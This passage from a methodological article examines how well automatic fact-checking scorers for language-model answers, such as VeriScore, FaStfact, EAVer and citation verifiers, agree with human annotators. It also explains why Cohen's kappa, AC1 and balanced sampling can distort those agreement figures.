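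*VERIFACT* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found similar problems in claims extracted by SAFE. Four annotators read 451 claims from answers to 14 prompts and judged 12.7% of them incomplete. About half of the incomplete claims had lost a condition. For example, one answer said that the price of gold could drop by 20 to 50% or more if demand for gold jewellery disappeared, but SAFE's claim left out the condition about demand. On average, each answer also contained 1.24 relations, such as a cause or an order of events, that no extracted claim expressed.

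In a second set, people repaired the incomplete claims, and Liu and colleagues ran their verifier on both versions. The verdict changed for 24.9% of the repaired claims. Most of the changes counted against the model that had written the answer, with fewer claims supported and more contradicted. If this rate also held for the 451 claims, about 3 in every 100 verdicts would be wrong because of incomplete claims alone. This is a rough guess, because Liu and colleagues chose answers with many incomplete claims for the second set.

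The reported kappa of 0.73 for the annotators' judgements of completeness is the average agreement between each annotator and the merged label, which already includes that annotator's vote. A single confident vote was enough to mark a claim incomplete, so an annotator who was sure of a fault that the other three had missed automatically agreed with the merged label. The kappa between two annotators was probably lower. Three language models given the same task reached only 0.33 to 0.48 with the merged label, which is a reason for caution when using a model to judge another program's extraction.

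Letting annotators edit the claims, as FACTORY did, should catch many of these faults. An annotator who can see the sentence can restore a missing "if" or correct a wrong name. But conditions and causes often sit in a neighbouring sentence, where an annotator checking one sentence at a time can easily overlook them. Claims missing from the list are also harder to notice, and Chen and colleagues mention edits but not additions. They don't report how often the annotators changed anything.

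Editing also complicates later comparison with the scorer. Suppose the scorer accepts "the price of gold could drop by 50%", and an annotator adds the missing condition and rejects the result. Their labels differ, but they apply to different claims. A study can count this as a disagreement, which tests the whole program, or leave it out and test only the verifier. Either is reasonable, but the study has to state which one its kappa measures.

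### FaStfact and EAVer

In *FaStfact*, Wan, Tan and colleagues (2025) let people add and delete claims as well as reword them. Their scorer processes long chunks of text instead of single sentences and skips the web search for claims it can already label with confidence. They ran it on four models' answers to 100 questions, 400 answers in all, and ten annotators corrected the output. On average, the annotators deleted 1.2 of the about 17 claims per answer, reworded 0.9 and added 2.2. Without the additions, roughly one claim in eight would have been left out of the test.

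The annotators' verdicts on the claims matched the scorer's in 85.3% of cases with five labels and in 92.9% with three (supported, not supported, irrelevant). On a tenth of the answers that several people annotated, they agreed with each other on 95.0% of the verdicts. Wan and colleagues give no kappa for either comparison. Their label counts allow an estimate for the three-label version, if the scorer used each label as often as people did:

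| | Agreement between scorer and people | Expected agreement | Estimated κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 87.5% | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| ExpertQA (specialist questions) | 95.6% | 0.85 | 0.71 |
| All 400 answers | 92.9% | 0.68 | 0.78 |

The scorer agrees with human annotators much more often on specialist questions than on biographies, but its kappa is no higher and perhaps slightly lower. The annotators found over 90% of the specialist claims supported, which raises the agreement expected by chance.

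FaStfact gave the answers an average score of 0.780 on a variant of F1@K, close to the 0.792 calculated from human labels. But its scores were about 0.16 too high on biographies and about 0.11 too low on HelloBench, a set of open-ended questions and essay tasks. These errors cancelled in the average, as errors also did in FActScore's error rate.

VeriScore was further from the human score on the same answers, at 0.899, and SAFE was further still, at 0.960. This comparison favours FaStfact because the human labels started from FaStfact's claims. People who correct a list usually leave most of it unchanged, so the corrected list will resemble the original in length and wording. The annotators could also accept some of FaStfact's verdicts directly, which may have raised agreement.

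Wan and colleagues separately used Gemini 2.0 Flash to look for claims that VeriScore had missed. The missing claims amounted to between 9.5% and 18.7% of the number extracted, depending on which model had written the answer. That is far less than Metropolitansky and Larson's results suggest, but it may be unreliable because Gemini attributed more than half of the missing claims to a relevance check, a step that SAFE has and VeriScore doesn't.

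*EAVer* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses Wan and colleagues' human labels to compare a wider range of scorers. Its own scorer, also called EAVer, is a small language model trained to do every step of the scoring itself. It groups related claims, searches only when its confidence is low and reuses what it finds, so it needs about 3 searches per answer instead of VeriScore's 19. The main measure is macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for supported and unsupported claims.

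Macro-F1 converts easily to kappa if the scorer and the human annotators call the same share s of claims supported. Let u = 1 − s, and let b be the share of all claims that the scorer gets wrong in each direction. Then

F1 for supported claims = 1 − b/s  
F1 for unsupported claims = 1 − b/u  
macro-F1 = 1 − b/(2su)  
κ = 1 − b/(su) = 2 × macro-F1 − 1

The conversion is only approximate if the shares differ. For GPT-4o in VeriScore's test, it gives 0.57 instead of 0.58, even though the shares were 71% and 55%.

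| Scorer | Macro-F1 | Approximate κ | Unsupported claims accepted | Claim extraction F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAVer | 74.1% | 0.48 | 36% | 74.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, without search | 72.2% | 0.44 | 42% | 65.3% |
| VeriFastScore, a faster successor to VeriScore | 65.0% | 0.30 | 36% | 46.1% |
| SAFE | 62.1% | 0.24 | 66% | 56.8% |
| VeriScore | 60.9% | 0.22 | 50% | 46.6% |

VeriScore's approximate kappa of 0.22 is far below the 0.58 from 2024, probably partly because the annotators had different evidence. In 2024 they judged claims from the same snippets as the verifier, whereas Wan and colleagues' annotators could use text from full web pages or search for themselves. If the snippets failed to confirm a claim but an annotator confirmed it elsewhere, that counts as a disagreement.

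How claims are matched may explain some of the rest. Each scorer extracts its own claims, so Zheng and colleagues paired them with the human-corrected ones by spelling. Two claims can be paired if their text is at least 50% similar, and only paired claims count towards macro-F1. "Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1903" could be paired with "Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1911" if neither had a closer match, and a verdict on one would then count as a verdict on the other.

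The last column of the table shows that 46.6% of the claims on the two lists combined were matched for VeriScore, compared with 74.2% for EAVer, so the two scorers were tested on different sets of claims. Zheng and colleagues suspect that older scorers do badly here because they extract too many small or redundant claims. That fits SAFE, but Metropolitansky and Larson found that VeriScore extracts too few. Extraction F1 doesn't show which problem a scorer has, because it falls whether the scorer extracts too many claims or too few. It also falls when a scorer words a claim differently from FaStfact, whose output the annotators had corrected.

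## The 2026 audit of VeriScore: 300 claims and two annotators

VeriScore's approximate kappa of 0.22 on the FaStfact labels reflects several kinds of error at once. In October 2026, Amatya and colleagues published a cleaner test, in which two people labelled VeriScore's own claims using a fixed set of search results.

The audit was part of a re-test of five methods for training models to be more factual, all with published gains. When each method was applied to the same small model, Llama 3.1 8B, and scored with VeriScore, none clearly beat the model without that training. One of them was Meta's method, with VeriScore in the reward. Its published precision on biographies rose from 26% to 47%, but in the re-test, with about a tenth of the training steps, precision stayed near 35%. Such results could mean that the methods don't work or that VeriScore fails to detect the improvement, so it matters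 how often VeriScore is wrong and in which direction.

### How the annotators worked

The sample had 300 claims, 50 from each of the five trained models and 50 from the untrained one. Two hundred came from biographies and 100 from answers to general factual questions. No answer contributed more than one claim, which kept a mistake in one answer from affecting several claims. Within each group, Amatya and colleagues spread the claims evenly over the four combinations of VeriScore's verdict (accepted or rejected) and a language model's judgment (relevant or irrelevant to the question).

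Two of the paper's authors labelled the claims independently, without seeing the automatic labels. For each claim, they saw the question, the sentence it came from, the neighbouring sentences and up to ten web search results. For claims from biographies, they also saw up to ten excerpts from the person's Wikipedia article. They judged the two kinds of evidence separately and could not use their own knowledge or run their own searches.

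The annotators used three labels. "Supported" meant that the evidence stated or clearly implied every part of the claim. "Not supported" meant that the evidence contradicted some part. "Cannot tell from evidence" covered everything else, including claims with only partial support, conflicting sources, or evidence about a namesake. For the comparison, Amatya and colleagues counted "Cannot tell from evidence" as unsupported, as VeriScore does.

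A later check of the first annotator's labels against these rules found some blanks and some labels that broke a rule. The annotator revised them where the objection seemed right. The paper mentions no such check for the second annotator. Correcting mistakes is reasonable, but correcting only one annotator's labels can create differences between the two sets.

Both annotators thought that 24 of the 300 items weren't claims. For example, VeriScore had extracted bare song titles from a biography of the singer Mindy Smith and marked them supported. Such items should probably have been left out of the comparison, but the second annotator's figures cover 289 items, so they include at least 13 of the 24.

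### Four kappas

| Web evidence | Claims | Same label | κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| First annotator and VeriScore | 261 | 79.7% | 0.58 |
| Second annotator and VeriScore | 289 | 75.1% | 0.49 |
| The two annotators | 261 | 77.8% | 0.50 |
| Annotators' consensus and VeriScore | 203 | 84.2% | 0.65 |

Amatya and colleagues put the figure from the last row first in their text, next to the agreement of 0.50 between the annotators. The two numbers come from different sets of claims, so comparing them doesn't show that VeriScore agrees with people better than people agree with each other.

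The consensus set contains the 203 claims that the annotators labeled the same way, out of the 261 that both had judged, and leaves out the other 58. The annotators' kappa with each other on this set is 1 by construction, so the fair comparison for VeriScore's kappa of 0.65 would be 1.

The 58 contested claims lower any scorer's average agreement with the two annotators. Only two labels remain after the merger, so on each contested claim VeriScore must match one annotator and contradict the other. It matched the first annotator on 208 claims, of which 171 were in the consensus set and 37 were contested, and it matched the second on the other 21 contested claims. Even a scorer that was right about every consensus claim would agree with the annotators on an average of only 89% of the 261 claims, because it could average no more than half on the contested ones.

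All three pairs can be compared on the same 261 claims:

| Pair | Same label | Share |
|---|---|---|
| First annotator and VeriScore | 208 | 79.7% |
| The two annotators | 203 | 77.8% |
| Second annotator and VeriScore | 192 | 73.6% |

VeriScore agrees with each annotator on an average of 200 of the 300 claims, and the annotators agree with each other on 203. By this measure, it is about as good as a third annotator. That is an achievement for a program, but the annotators' kappa of 0.50 is a low standard to match, especially since both read the same ten search results under the same written rules.

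Other studies show how much the choice of items can affect agreement. *CompOrca* (2026) used a language model to judge whether answers in a training set comply with the user's request. Dropping every item on which repeated runs of the judge disagreed cut the set from 450 items to 300 and raised agreement with people from 83.3% to 92.0%, without changing any label. In *VeriTrail* (2025), a study of claims checked against given source texts, agreement between annotators fell to a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.38 on claims where at least one of them had reported being unsure.

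Consensus labels are still useful for finding out what kind of mistakes VeriScore makes. If two people independently reach the same verdict, it is more likely to be right, and a scorer that contradicts it has probably made a mistake. But the consensus set can't be used to rank VeriScore against the annotators who produced the labels.

### Where VeriScore goes wrong

Amatya and colleagues don't print the table of counts, but they report that the annotators confirmed 97% of the claims VeriScore accepted and 65% of those it rejected. Together with the 203 claims and the 84.2% agreement, this is enough to rebuild it:

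| | VeriScore: supported | VeriScore: unsupported | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Both annotators: supported** | 118 | 28 | 146 |
| **Both annotators: unsupported** | 4 | 53 | 57 |
| **Total** | 122 | 81 | 203 |

The table returns the published kappa:

pₒ = (118 + 53) / 203 = 0.842  
pₑ = (146 × 122 + 57 × 81) / 203² = 0.544  
κ = (0.842 − 0.544) / (1 − 0.544) ≈ 0.65

The published rates are rounded, so two slightly different tables also fit them, with 119 and 52 or 120 and 51 in the agreeing cells. The disagreeing cells are 28 and 4 in all three tables.

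Of VeriScore's 32 errors, 28 were wrong rejections. Two careful readers of the search results will nearly always agree with VeriScore when it accepts a claim, but the evidence supports about a third of the claims it rejects. Some of these wrong rejections may come from lost context, since the annotators could read the sentence around the claim and VeriScore's verifier receives only the claim and the search results.

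Song and colleagues found the reverse when they tested GPT-4o as the verifier in 2024. Their counts imply 57 wrong acceptances and 7 wrong rejections. The two tests have similar kappas, 0.58 and 0.65, which don't show that one verifier was too lenient and the other too strict. The reversal could come from the verifier model, the texts or a different idea of what counts as support. Whatever the cause, it is unsafe to assume which way an unaudited version of VeriScore errs, such as the one running on GPT-5 in *Only Say What You Know*.

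### What this does to reported precision

If VeriScore wrongly rejects many claims and wrongly accepts few, its precision figures are too low. The untrained model's biographies contained 27.6 claims on average, of which VeriScore accepted 12.0, or 43%. (The paper's own precision figure is 35%, because it averages over biographies instead of pooling the claims.) Applying the audit's rates gives

12.0 × 118/122 + 15.6 × 28/81 ≈ 17.0 supported claims

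which is 62% of the 27.6. On the general questions, the same calculation raises the share from 68% to 77%. The underestimate shrinks as precision rises, because there are fewer rejected claims to get wrong. For a model with more than about 91% of its claims accepted, the wrong acceptances would outnumber the wrong rejections and VeriScore would be slightly too generous.

These corrections are rough. The 65% comes from 81 claims, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 55% to 76%, and the corrected figure for biographies ranges from 56% to 67%. A more serious weakness is that the consensus set left out many rejected claims. If the balancing worked as planned, about 150 claims in the sample should have been rejections, but the two annotators agreed on a verdict for only 81 of them, compared with 122 of about 150 acceptances. Rejected claims seem to be harder to judge, and the 65% excludes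 the ones the annotators disagreed on.

In the worst case, every claim outside the consensus set was unsupported, and the annotators would have confirmed support for only 118 of 150 acceptances and 28 of 150 rejections. Precision would then be 45% for the biographies, still slightly above VeriScore's 43%, but 59% for the general questions, below VeriScore's 68%. Amatya and colleagues' conclusion that VeriScore's precision is "if anything, an underestimate" is well supported for the biographies but only likely for the rest.

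A constant bias would do little harm when comparing training methods. If 97% of accepted claims and 35% of rejected ones are supported for every model, the differences between models shrink to about 62% of their measured size and the ranking stays the same. But the audit is too small to show that the bias is constant. It has only 13 or 14 rejections for each of the six models, 81 in total, which leaves a margin of error of about 25 percentage points on each model's rate of wrong rejections. If 10 more of every 100 rejections were wrong for one model than for another, VeriScore would underrate that model's biographies by almost 6 extra points. That is more than the measured difference in precision between the untrained model and three of the trained ones, which was within 1.5 points.

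The language model that judged relevance also erred mostly in one direction, by removing relevant claims. The annotators' consensus agreed with 99% of its decisions to keep a claim but only 55% of its decisions to remove one, with a kappa of 0.62, even though the annotators were told to choose "Irrelevant" when unsure. The drop in precision of 4 to 15 points after filtering out irrelevant claims is therefore an upper limit.

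### Why 84% is not VeriScore's overall agreement

Amatya and colleagues sampled equal numbers of claims that VeriScore accepted and rejected, which is a good way to learn about both kinds of verdict. But VeriScore's acceptances are much more reliable than its rejections, so its overall agreement with the annotators depends on the proportion of each, which the sample fixed in advance. They note that agreement on the sample isn't the same as agreement on all claims.

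Weighting the two confirmation rates by how often VeriScore accepts claims from the untrained model gives different answers for different texts:

| | Claims accepted | Estimated agreement | Estimated κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus set | 60% | 84% | 0.65 |
| Biographies | 43% | 79% | 0.59 |
| General questions | 68% | 87% | 0.67 |

These estimates still apply only to claims on which both annotators would agree. They also correct for only one of the two properties on which the sample was balanced. The language model labelled about half of the sampled claims irrelevant, but only about 12% of the accepted claims in the untrained model's biographies. If VeriScore is more accurate on generic statements about garden designers than on facts about one particular garden designer, the sample overstates its accuracy. Separate confirmation rates for relevant and irrelevant claims would show whether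 it does, and they can be calculated from the audit's labels.

Correcting for an unbalanced sample can matter more than this. In *CompOrca*, the judge matched people on 92.0% of the sampled items on which its repeated runs were unanimous. The sample contained too many cases of non-compliance, where the judge was weaker, and after weighting, the estimate for the whole dataset was 97.2%. Papers often don't apply this correction to kappa. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026), which tests language models that judge the conduct of AI agents, weights its precision and recall to represent the full set of cases but calculates kappa on the unweighted sample. A person checked ten cases per judge, chosen so that four were positive, three negative and three borderline. Kappa on such a sample mostly reflects the judge's performance on that mixture of cases.

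### A second run and a second source

VeriScore doesn't always produce the same claims from the same text. When Amatya and colleagues scored the same answers twice, the two lists of claims were identical for fewer than half of the answers. Many of the differences may be small changes of wording, but each claim is also a search query, so rewording it can change the search results and the verdict. The 300 claims in the audit came from existing lists, so the kappas don't measure this variation.

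When VeriScore extracts no claims from an answer, it assigns a precision of zero by convention, which doesn't measure whether the answer is true. FAITH, one of the five methods, led the model to reply in a word or two, so there was often nothing to extract from its answers to the general questions. FAITH's precision on those questions was 10%, or 78% when answers with no extracted claims were excluded.

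Amatya and colleagues also had the same verifier recheck the biography claims against 25-word passages from the person's Wikipedia article instead of web results. For the untrained model, the number of supported claims per biography fell from 12.0 to 5.5 and precision from 35% to 14%. Only about two fifths of the claims supported by web results were also supported by the Wikipedia passages, but nearly all the claims supported by Wikipedia were also supported by web results. Most of the claims that lost support probably did so because the article didn't mention them or the search missed the right passage, not because they were false.

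The ranking also changed. Two of the trained models scored slightly below the untrained one on web evidence but above it on Wikipedia evidence, one by a statistically significant margin.

The verifier's web-based and Wikipedia-based verdicts on the untrained model's claims agree 73% of the time. It finds 43% of claims supported on the web and about 20% on Wikipedia, so the agreement expected by chance is 0.54 and kappa is about 0.41. This is lower than the agreement between the two human annotators, who worked from a single source.

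The annotators' Wikipedia labels tell a different story from their web labels:

| Wikipedia evidence | Claims | Same label | κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| First annotator and verifier | 173 | 79.2% | 0.50 |
| Second annotator and verifier | 192 | 67.7% | 0.32 |
| The two annotators | 173 | 82.1% | 0.64 |
| Annotators' consensus and verifier | 142 | 77.5% | 0.50 |

The two annotators agreed with each other more than the verifier agreed with their consensus, even though the consensus excludes the contested claims. Excluding them doesn't guarantee high agreement if the scorer makes enough mistakes on the easy claims. The verifier also wrongly accepted some claims and wrongly rejected others. The consensus matched 76% of its acceptances and 78% of its rejections, so the strictness that VeriScore showed with web results isn't a fixed trait of the verifier.

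The annotators disagreed on 31 of these claims, and the verifier's label matched the first annotator's on 27 of them. The published kappas are consistent with each other only if the second annotator was more lenient in nearly all 31 cases. This suggests that the annotators applied different standards for support rather than making random mistakes. Only the first annotator's labels went through a check, which may have contributed to the difference. Under the rules, a claim with partial support is labeled "Cannot tell", which is easy to forget when most of a sentence is supported.

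### Fixed evidence and free search

The annotators in the audit judged each claim from the search results they were given, so a failed search didn't count against VeriScore. This design tests only the verifier. If annotators can search for themselves, their labels also test the search, and if they can correct the claims as well, the labels test the extractor too.

The difference can be large. Suppose a scorer checks 1,000 claims, 700 of them true, and its search finds good evidence for 560 of those. The verifier accepts 90% of the claims that have good evidence and 5% of the rest. One group of annotators labels the claims using the scorer's search results, and another searches freely until it has confirmed every true claim.

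| | Fixed evidence | Free search |
|---|---|---|
| Supported according to people | 560 | 700 |
| Supported according to the scorer | 526 | 526 |
| Different labels | 78 | 204 |
| κ | 0.84 | 0.58 |

Both kappas are correct and describe the same scorer. Someone choosing between two verifiers needs the first, because a bad search would only obscure the comparison. Reading "53% supported" as an estimate of how much of a text is true requires the second. The audit's 0.65 is of the first kind. Chen and colleagues got 0.61 for the retrieval baseline and 0.65 for EWE. Their annotators could search the web, so these figures are closer to the second kind, and the match with the audit's 0.65 is a coincidence.

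Real annotators don't confirm every true claim. Song and colleagues took 15 claims that their annotators had found inconclusive and tried to settle them by opening the full web pages. One was supported by a notice at the bottom of a page, which the search snippet had left out. Two were too vague to check, including one about unnamed archaeologists who found Roman weapons one summer. For the other 12, the researchers searched Google again and found only one weak contradiction. With claims like these, free search takes a lot of time and changes few labels. But 15 claims is a small sample, and they came from a test in which more than 40% were inconclusive. In a set with more obscure but specific facts, a second search might find much more.

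Models also do worse when they have to locate the evidence. Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, had six language models judge 1,738 claims from answers to questions about misleading posts on Japanese social media. The models got either the passage that human annotators had based their label on, a longer stretch of the page around that passage, or extracts from up to ten pages that included it. The score is macro-F1 over three labels: supported, refuted and not enough information.

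| | Deciding passage | Longer extract | Up to ten pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.770 | 0.701 | 0.700 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.753 | 0.718 | 0.705 |
| Weakest open model | 0.691 | 0.569 | 0.458 |

All six models scored within 0.08 of each other when given the deciding passage, but the gap grew to 0.25 when they were given ten pages. For the two commercial models, nearly all of the loss came from having to read more text rather than from having to choose between pages. The weakest model lost heavily at both steps. A validation study that gives the verifier the right passage would therefore have rated the six models as similar. Even the hardest condition was easier than real use, because the text provided always included the deciding passage.

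People also benefit from a ready-made passage. Two new annotators relabelled 50 of these claims using the passage that had settled each one, and both agreed with the original label on 94% of them. The two annotators in the VeriScore audit, who had to look through ten search results per claim, agreed with each other on 78%. The claims and labels differ, so the evidence doesn't explain the whole gap, but a high agreement figure means less when someone has already found the relevant passage.

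When one annotator found support for a claim and another couldn't tell, Niwa and colleagues kept the label "supported" because the first annotator could point to a passage. Amatya and colleagues left such claims out of the consensus. Under Niwa's rule, many of Amatya's 58 contested claims would probably have counted as supported, and VeriScore would have been correct only if it had labelled them supported too.

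*Factcheck-Bench* (2023) combined fixed evidence with free search. Its annotators first judged each claim from about five pieces of automatically retrieved evidence, and searched by hand only if these didn't settle it. If a study like this records verdicts from before and after the manual search, the same annotators can supply both kappas. The first would show how well the verifier judges claims from its evidence, and the difference between the two would show how much the scorer loses through its search.

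## Citation checking: high agreement with a low kappa

A verifier that checks citations doesn't have to search for evidence, because each sentence cites its source. In *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (July 2026), Goo, Kim and colleagues ran several verifiers on 300 cited sentences from answers by OpenScholar and PaperQA2, two systems that answer research questions from scientific papers. Each verifier decided whether the cited passage supports the sentence.

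Two of the verifiers were AttrScore, a small model trained to judge whether a passage backs a statement, and GPT-4o. They agreed on 92.3% of the citations, but their kappa was only 0.26. The published shares are enough to rebuild the table of counts:

| | GPT-4o: supported | GPT-4o: flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AttrScore: supported** | 272 | 15 | 287 |
| **AttrScore: flagged** | 8 | 5 | 13 |
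| **Total** | 280 | 20 | 300 |

Almost all the agreement comes from citations that both verifiers accepted. AttrScore flagged 13 citations and GPT-4o flagged 20, but only five were the same. Goo and colleagues calculate agreement on flagged citations as 2 × 5 / (13 + 20), or 0.30. They also report Gwet's AC1, an alternative to kappa, which is 0.91 for the same table.

Five shared flags are more than chance would produce, since 13 and 20 flags placed independently would overlap on fewer than one citation on average. But kappa depends heavily on those five. If GPT-4o had accepted one of them, kappa would have dropped to 0.21. The published 95% interval runs from 0.05 to 0.48.

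All these figures compare programs with each other. Nobody labelled the 300 citations by hand, so the figures don't show which verifier was right about the 23 disputed citations, or whether both were right about the other 277.

A third verifier, DeBERTa-NLI, was much stricter and flagged 53 citations:

| Pair | Flags | Shared flags | Same verdict | κ | Agreement on flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
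| AttrScore and GPT-4o | 13 and 20 | 5 | 92.3% | 0.26 | 0.30 |
| AttrScore and DeBERTa | 13 and 53 | 9 | 84.0% | 0.22 | 0.27 |
| GPT-4o and DeBERTa | 20 and 53 | 11 | 83.0% | 0.23 | 0.30 |

The values in the last column are nearly equal, but for different reasons. DeBERTa flagged 9 of the 13 citations that AttrScore flagged, plus 44 others, so those two differ mostly in strictness. With 13 and 53 flags, their agreement on flags could not have exceeded 0.39. AttrScore and GPT-4o flagged similar numbers of citations and could have reached 0.79, but they mostly flagged different ones. Goo and colleagues write that when one verifier flags a citation, another accepts it in 60 to 80% of cases. The counts give a wider range, from 31% of AttrScore's flagged citations accepted by DeBERTa to 83% of DeBERTa's accepted by AttrScore.

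### Where the study does use human labels

Goo and colleagues compared the verifiers with human labels on SciFact, a public set of scientific claims paired with passages. On 208 pairs, kappa was 0.46 for AttrScore, 0.31 for GPT-4o and 0.16 for DeBERTa. AttrScore's score is somewhat inflated because they had chosen its prompt on the same pairs, and its kappa on 802 other pairs was 0.38.

These results don't carry over directly to the 300 citations. On SciFact, DeBERTa rejected 75% of the claims that people had called supported and 97% of the others. At those rates it would flag at least three quarters of any set of citations, but it flagged only 18% of the 300. At its own SciFact rates, GPT-4o would have flagged at least 54%, but it flagged 7%. The citations were evidently much easier to accept than SciFact's claims, perhaps because the systems had written many of the sentences by paraphrasing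 the cited passage.

The share of unsupported citations in the same answers ranged from about 3% to about 18% depending on the verifier. Goo and colleagues attribute much of this range to strict verifiers rejecting good citations. This is plausible given DeBERTa's record on SciFact, but only human labels on these citations could show how much of the range such rejections explain.

### One scorer, three kappas

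High agreement with a low kappa is common when one label is rare. Suppose a scorer correctly accepts 90% of true claims and correctly rejects 90% of false ones, and that the human labels are always right. It checks three sets of 1,000 claims that differ only in how many are true:

| | 50% true | 90% true | 97% true |
|---|---|---|---|
| True and accepted | 450 | 810 | 873 |
| True but rejected | 50 | 90 | 97 |
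| False but accepted | 50 | 10 | 3 |
| False and rejected | 450 | 90 | 27 |
| Observed agreement | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Expected agreement | 0.50 | 0.756 | 0.853 |
| **κ** | **0.80** | **0.59** | **0.32** |
| Rejected claims that are false | 90% | 50% | 22% |

The scorer is equally accurate on each kind of claim in all three sets, but kappa falls from 0.80 to 0.32. Let p be the share of claims that are true, q the share that the scorer accepts, T the share of true claims it accepts and F the share of false claims it rejects. Then

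κ = 2p(1 − p)(T + F − 1) / [p(1 − q) + q(1 − p)]

T and F describe the scorer's accuracy, and p describes the text. As p approaches 1, the numerator approaches zero and the denominator approaches the share of true claims that the scorer wrongly rejects. Any scorer that sometimes rejects true claims will therefore have a kappa near zero on a text with almost no errors.

When 97% of claims are true, kappa also depends mostly on how the scorer treats true claims. If the scorer caught every false claim instead of 90% of them, kappa would rise only from 0.32 to 0.35. If it instead wrongly rejected half as many true claims, kappa would rise to 0.49. Someone choosing a scorer by kappa on such a text could easily pick one that misses more false claims.

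Kappa between human annotators falls in the same way. *Some common errors of experimental design, interpretation and inference in agreement studies* (Erdmann, De Mast and Warrens, 2015) gives the example of a medical test that is right for 95% of patients with a disorder and 95% of those without it. If the test is run twice on each patient and the errors are independent, kappa between the two results is 0.81 when half the patients have the disorder and 0.14 when 1% do. Two human annotators with the same accuracy and independent errors would have a kappa of 0.81 on the first set of claims, 0.61 on the second and 0.33 on the third. The scorer's 0.32 on the third set is only "fair" on Landis and Koch's scale, but it is almost the same as the 0.33 these annotators would reach. Human–human kappa is therefore a valid benchmark for the scorer only if it comes from the same items, or at least from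 items with the same share of errors.

### Samples balanced on the scorer's verdicts

Researchers who expect few errors often avoid a random sample because annotators would mostly be labelling obviously true claims. Instead, they draw equal numbers of claims that the scorer accepted and claims that it rejected. The 2026 audit of VeriScore did this, and the EWE study drew evenly from sentences with different numbers of rejected claims.

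In the set with 90% true claims, the scorer accepts 820 claims, of which 810 are true, and rejects 180, of which 90 are true. A balanced sample of 1,000 claims from a larger text of the same kind would look like this:

| | Random sample | Balanced sample | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| True and accepted | 810 | 494 | 1.64 |
| True but rejected | 90 | 250 | 0.36 |
| False but accepted | 10 | 6 | 1.64 |
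| False and rejected | 90 | 250 | 0.36 |
| Observed agreement | 90% | 74% | |
| κ | 0.59 | 0.49 | |

Balancing lowers agreement here because it raises the share of rejections, half of which are wrong. Multiplying each count by a weight corrects for this. The weight is the verdict's share in the full text divided by its share in the sample. The scorer accepts 82% of the claims in the full text and 50% of those in the sample, so accepted claims get a weight of 0.82 / 0.50 = 1.64 and rejected claims get 0.18 / 0.50 = 0.36. Applying these weights to the balanced column reproduces the random column, apart from rounding, and kappa is again 0.59.

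Balancing a sample can also raise kappa. At the rates the audit's annotators found for VeriScore, kappa is 0.62 on a balanced sample but would be 0.55 on a text in which VeriScore accepted 95% of the claims. Balancing on the human labels has a larger effect. With 500 true and 500 false claims, the scorer in the example would have a kappa of 0.80, the same as in the first set.

Erdmann and colleagues warn against balanced samples for this reason, and note that several papers on kappa recommend them. They illustrate the danger with a study of chest examinations in which four doctors looked for a certain sign in 24 patients, with a kappa of 0.50. Doctors who correctly recognise the sign in 92% of patients who have it, and its absence in 93% of those who don't, would get that kappa if 10% of the patients had it. If the sign were present in only 1% of the people the researchers had in mind, kappa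 would be 0.10. (The error rates are invented for the illustration.)

Weighting removes the bias, but the estimate is still imprecise when the sample contains few of the false claims that the scorer accepted. Suppose annotators label 150 accepted and 150 rejected claims from the text with 90% true claims. They should find about two false claims among the accepted ones, which would imply that the scorer catches 89% of all false claims. If by chance they found none, the estimate would be 100%, and if they found four, it would be 80%. A balanced sample is therefore better for estimating how far to trust a rejection than for estimating how many errors the scorer misses, which it does poorly.

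### Prevalence-adjusted kappa, AC1 and class-specific agreement

Statisticians have proposed several agreement measures that don't fall sharply when one label is rare. We can calculate all of them from the table with 90% true claims, where observed agreement is 0.90.

**Prevalence-adjusted kappa** keeps kappa's formula but always sets expected agreement to 0.5, as if both raters used the two labels equally often. Menzner and Leidner (2026), in *Multi-Label Agreement*, trace this version to Byrt, Bishop and Carlin (1993). With two labels it simplifies to

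2pₒ − 1 = 2 × 0.90 − 1 = 0.80

It contains the same information as the plain percentage, on a different scale.

**AC1** also keeps the formula but estimates chance agreement differently. Its inventor, Kilem Gwet, assumes that a rater is certain about some items and flips a coin on the rest. If at least one of the two raters flips a coin, they agree half the time, so chance agreement is half the share of such items. Nobody can observe that share. Gwet estimates it as 4π(1 − π), where π is the average of the two raters' shares of "true" labels, on the reasoning that an even split of labels hints at guessing. The baseline is therefore 2π(1 − π), which can never exceed 0.5. Here π is (0.90 + 0.82) / 2 = 0.86, so

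baseline = 2 × 0.86 × 0.14 = 0.241  
AC1 = (0.90 − 0.241) / (1 − 0.241) = 0.87

**Class-specific agreement** treats each label separately. It is twice the number of items to which both raters gave the label, divided by the total number of times either rater used it:

false claims: 2 × 90 / (100 + 180) = 0.64  
true claims: 2 × 810 / (900 + 820) = 0.94

The first figure is the same as the F1 for unsupported claims in the appendix of FActScore (Min et al.), and the same as the "agreement on flags" in the citation study.

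The measures move in different directions as errors become rarer:

| | 50% true | 90% true | 97% true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen's κ | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.32 |
| Prevalence-adjusted kappa | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| AC1 | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| Agreement on true claims | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Agreement on false claims | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.35 |

### The dispute over the paradox

Feinstein and Cicchetti (1990) described two paradoxes of kappa in *High agreement but low Kappa*, as *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* explains. The first is that kappa can be low despite high agreement when both raters give nearly all items the same label. The second is that kappa can be higher when the raters use the labels at different rates. Both show up in the citation study. If GPT-4o alone had flagged all 23 disputed citations, it would have flagged 28 in total and AttrScore only 5. Kappa would have risen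 from 0.26 to 0.28, even though the two verifiers would have differed more in strictness.

The complaint makes sense if you want to know how often two raters will disagree. *Clinicians are right not to like Cohen's κ* compares two cases in which a pair of rheumatologists agreed on 38 of 46 patients. Kappa was 0.63 when they saw progression in 37% of the patients, and works out at about 0.45 when they saw it in 80%. In both cases, a patient who asked for a second opinion would have had a 17% chance of getting a different one.

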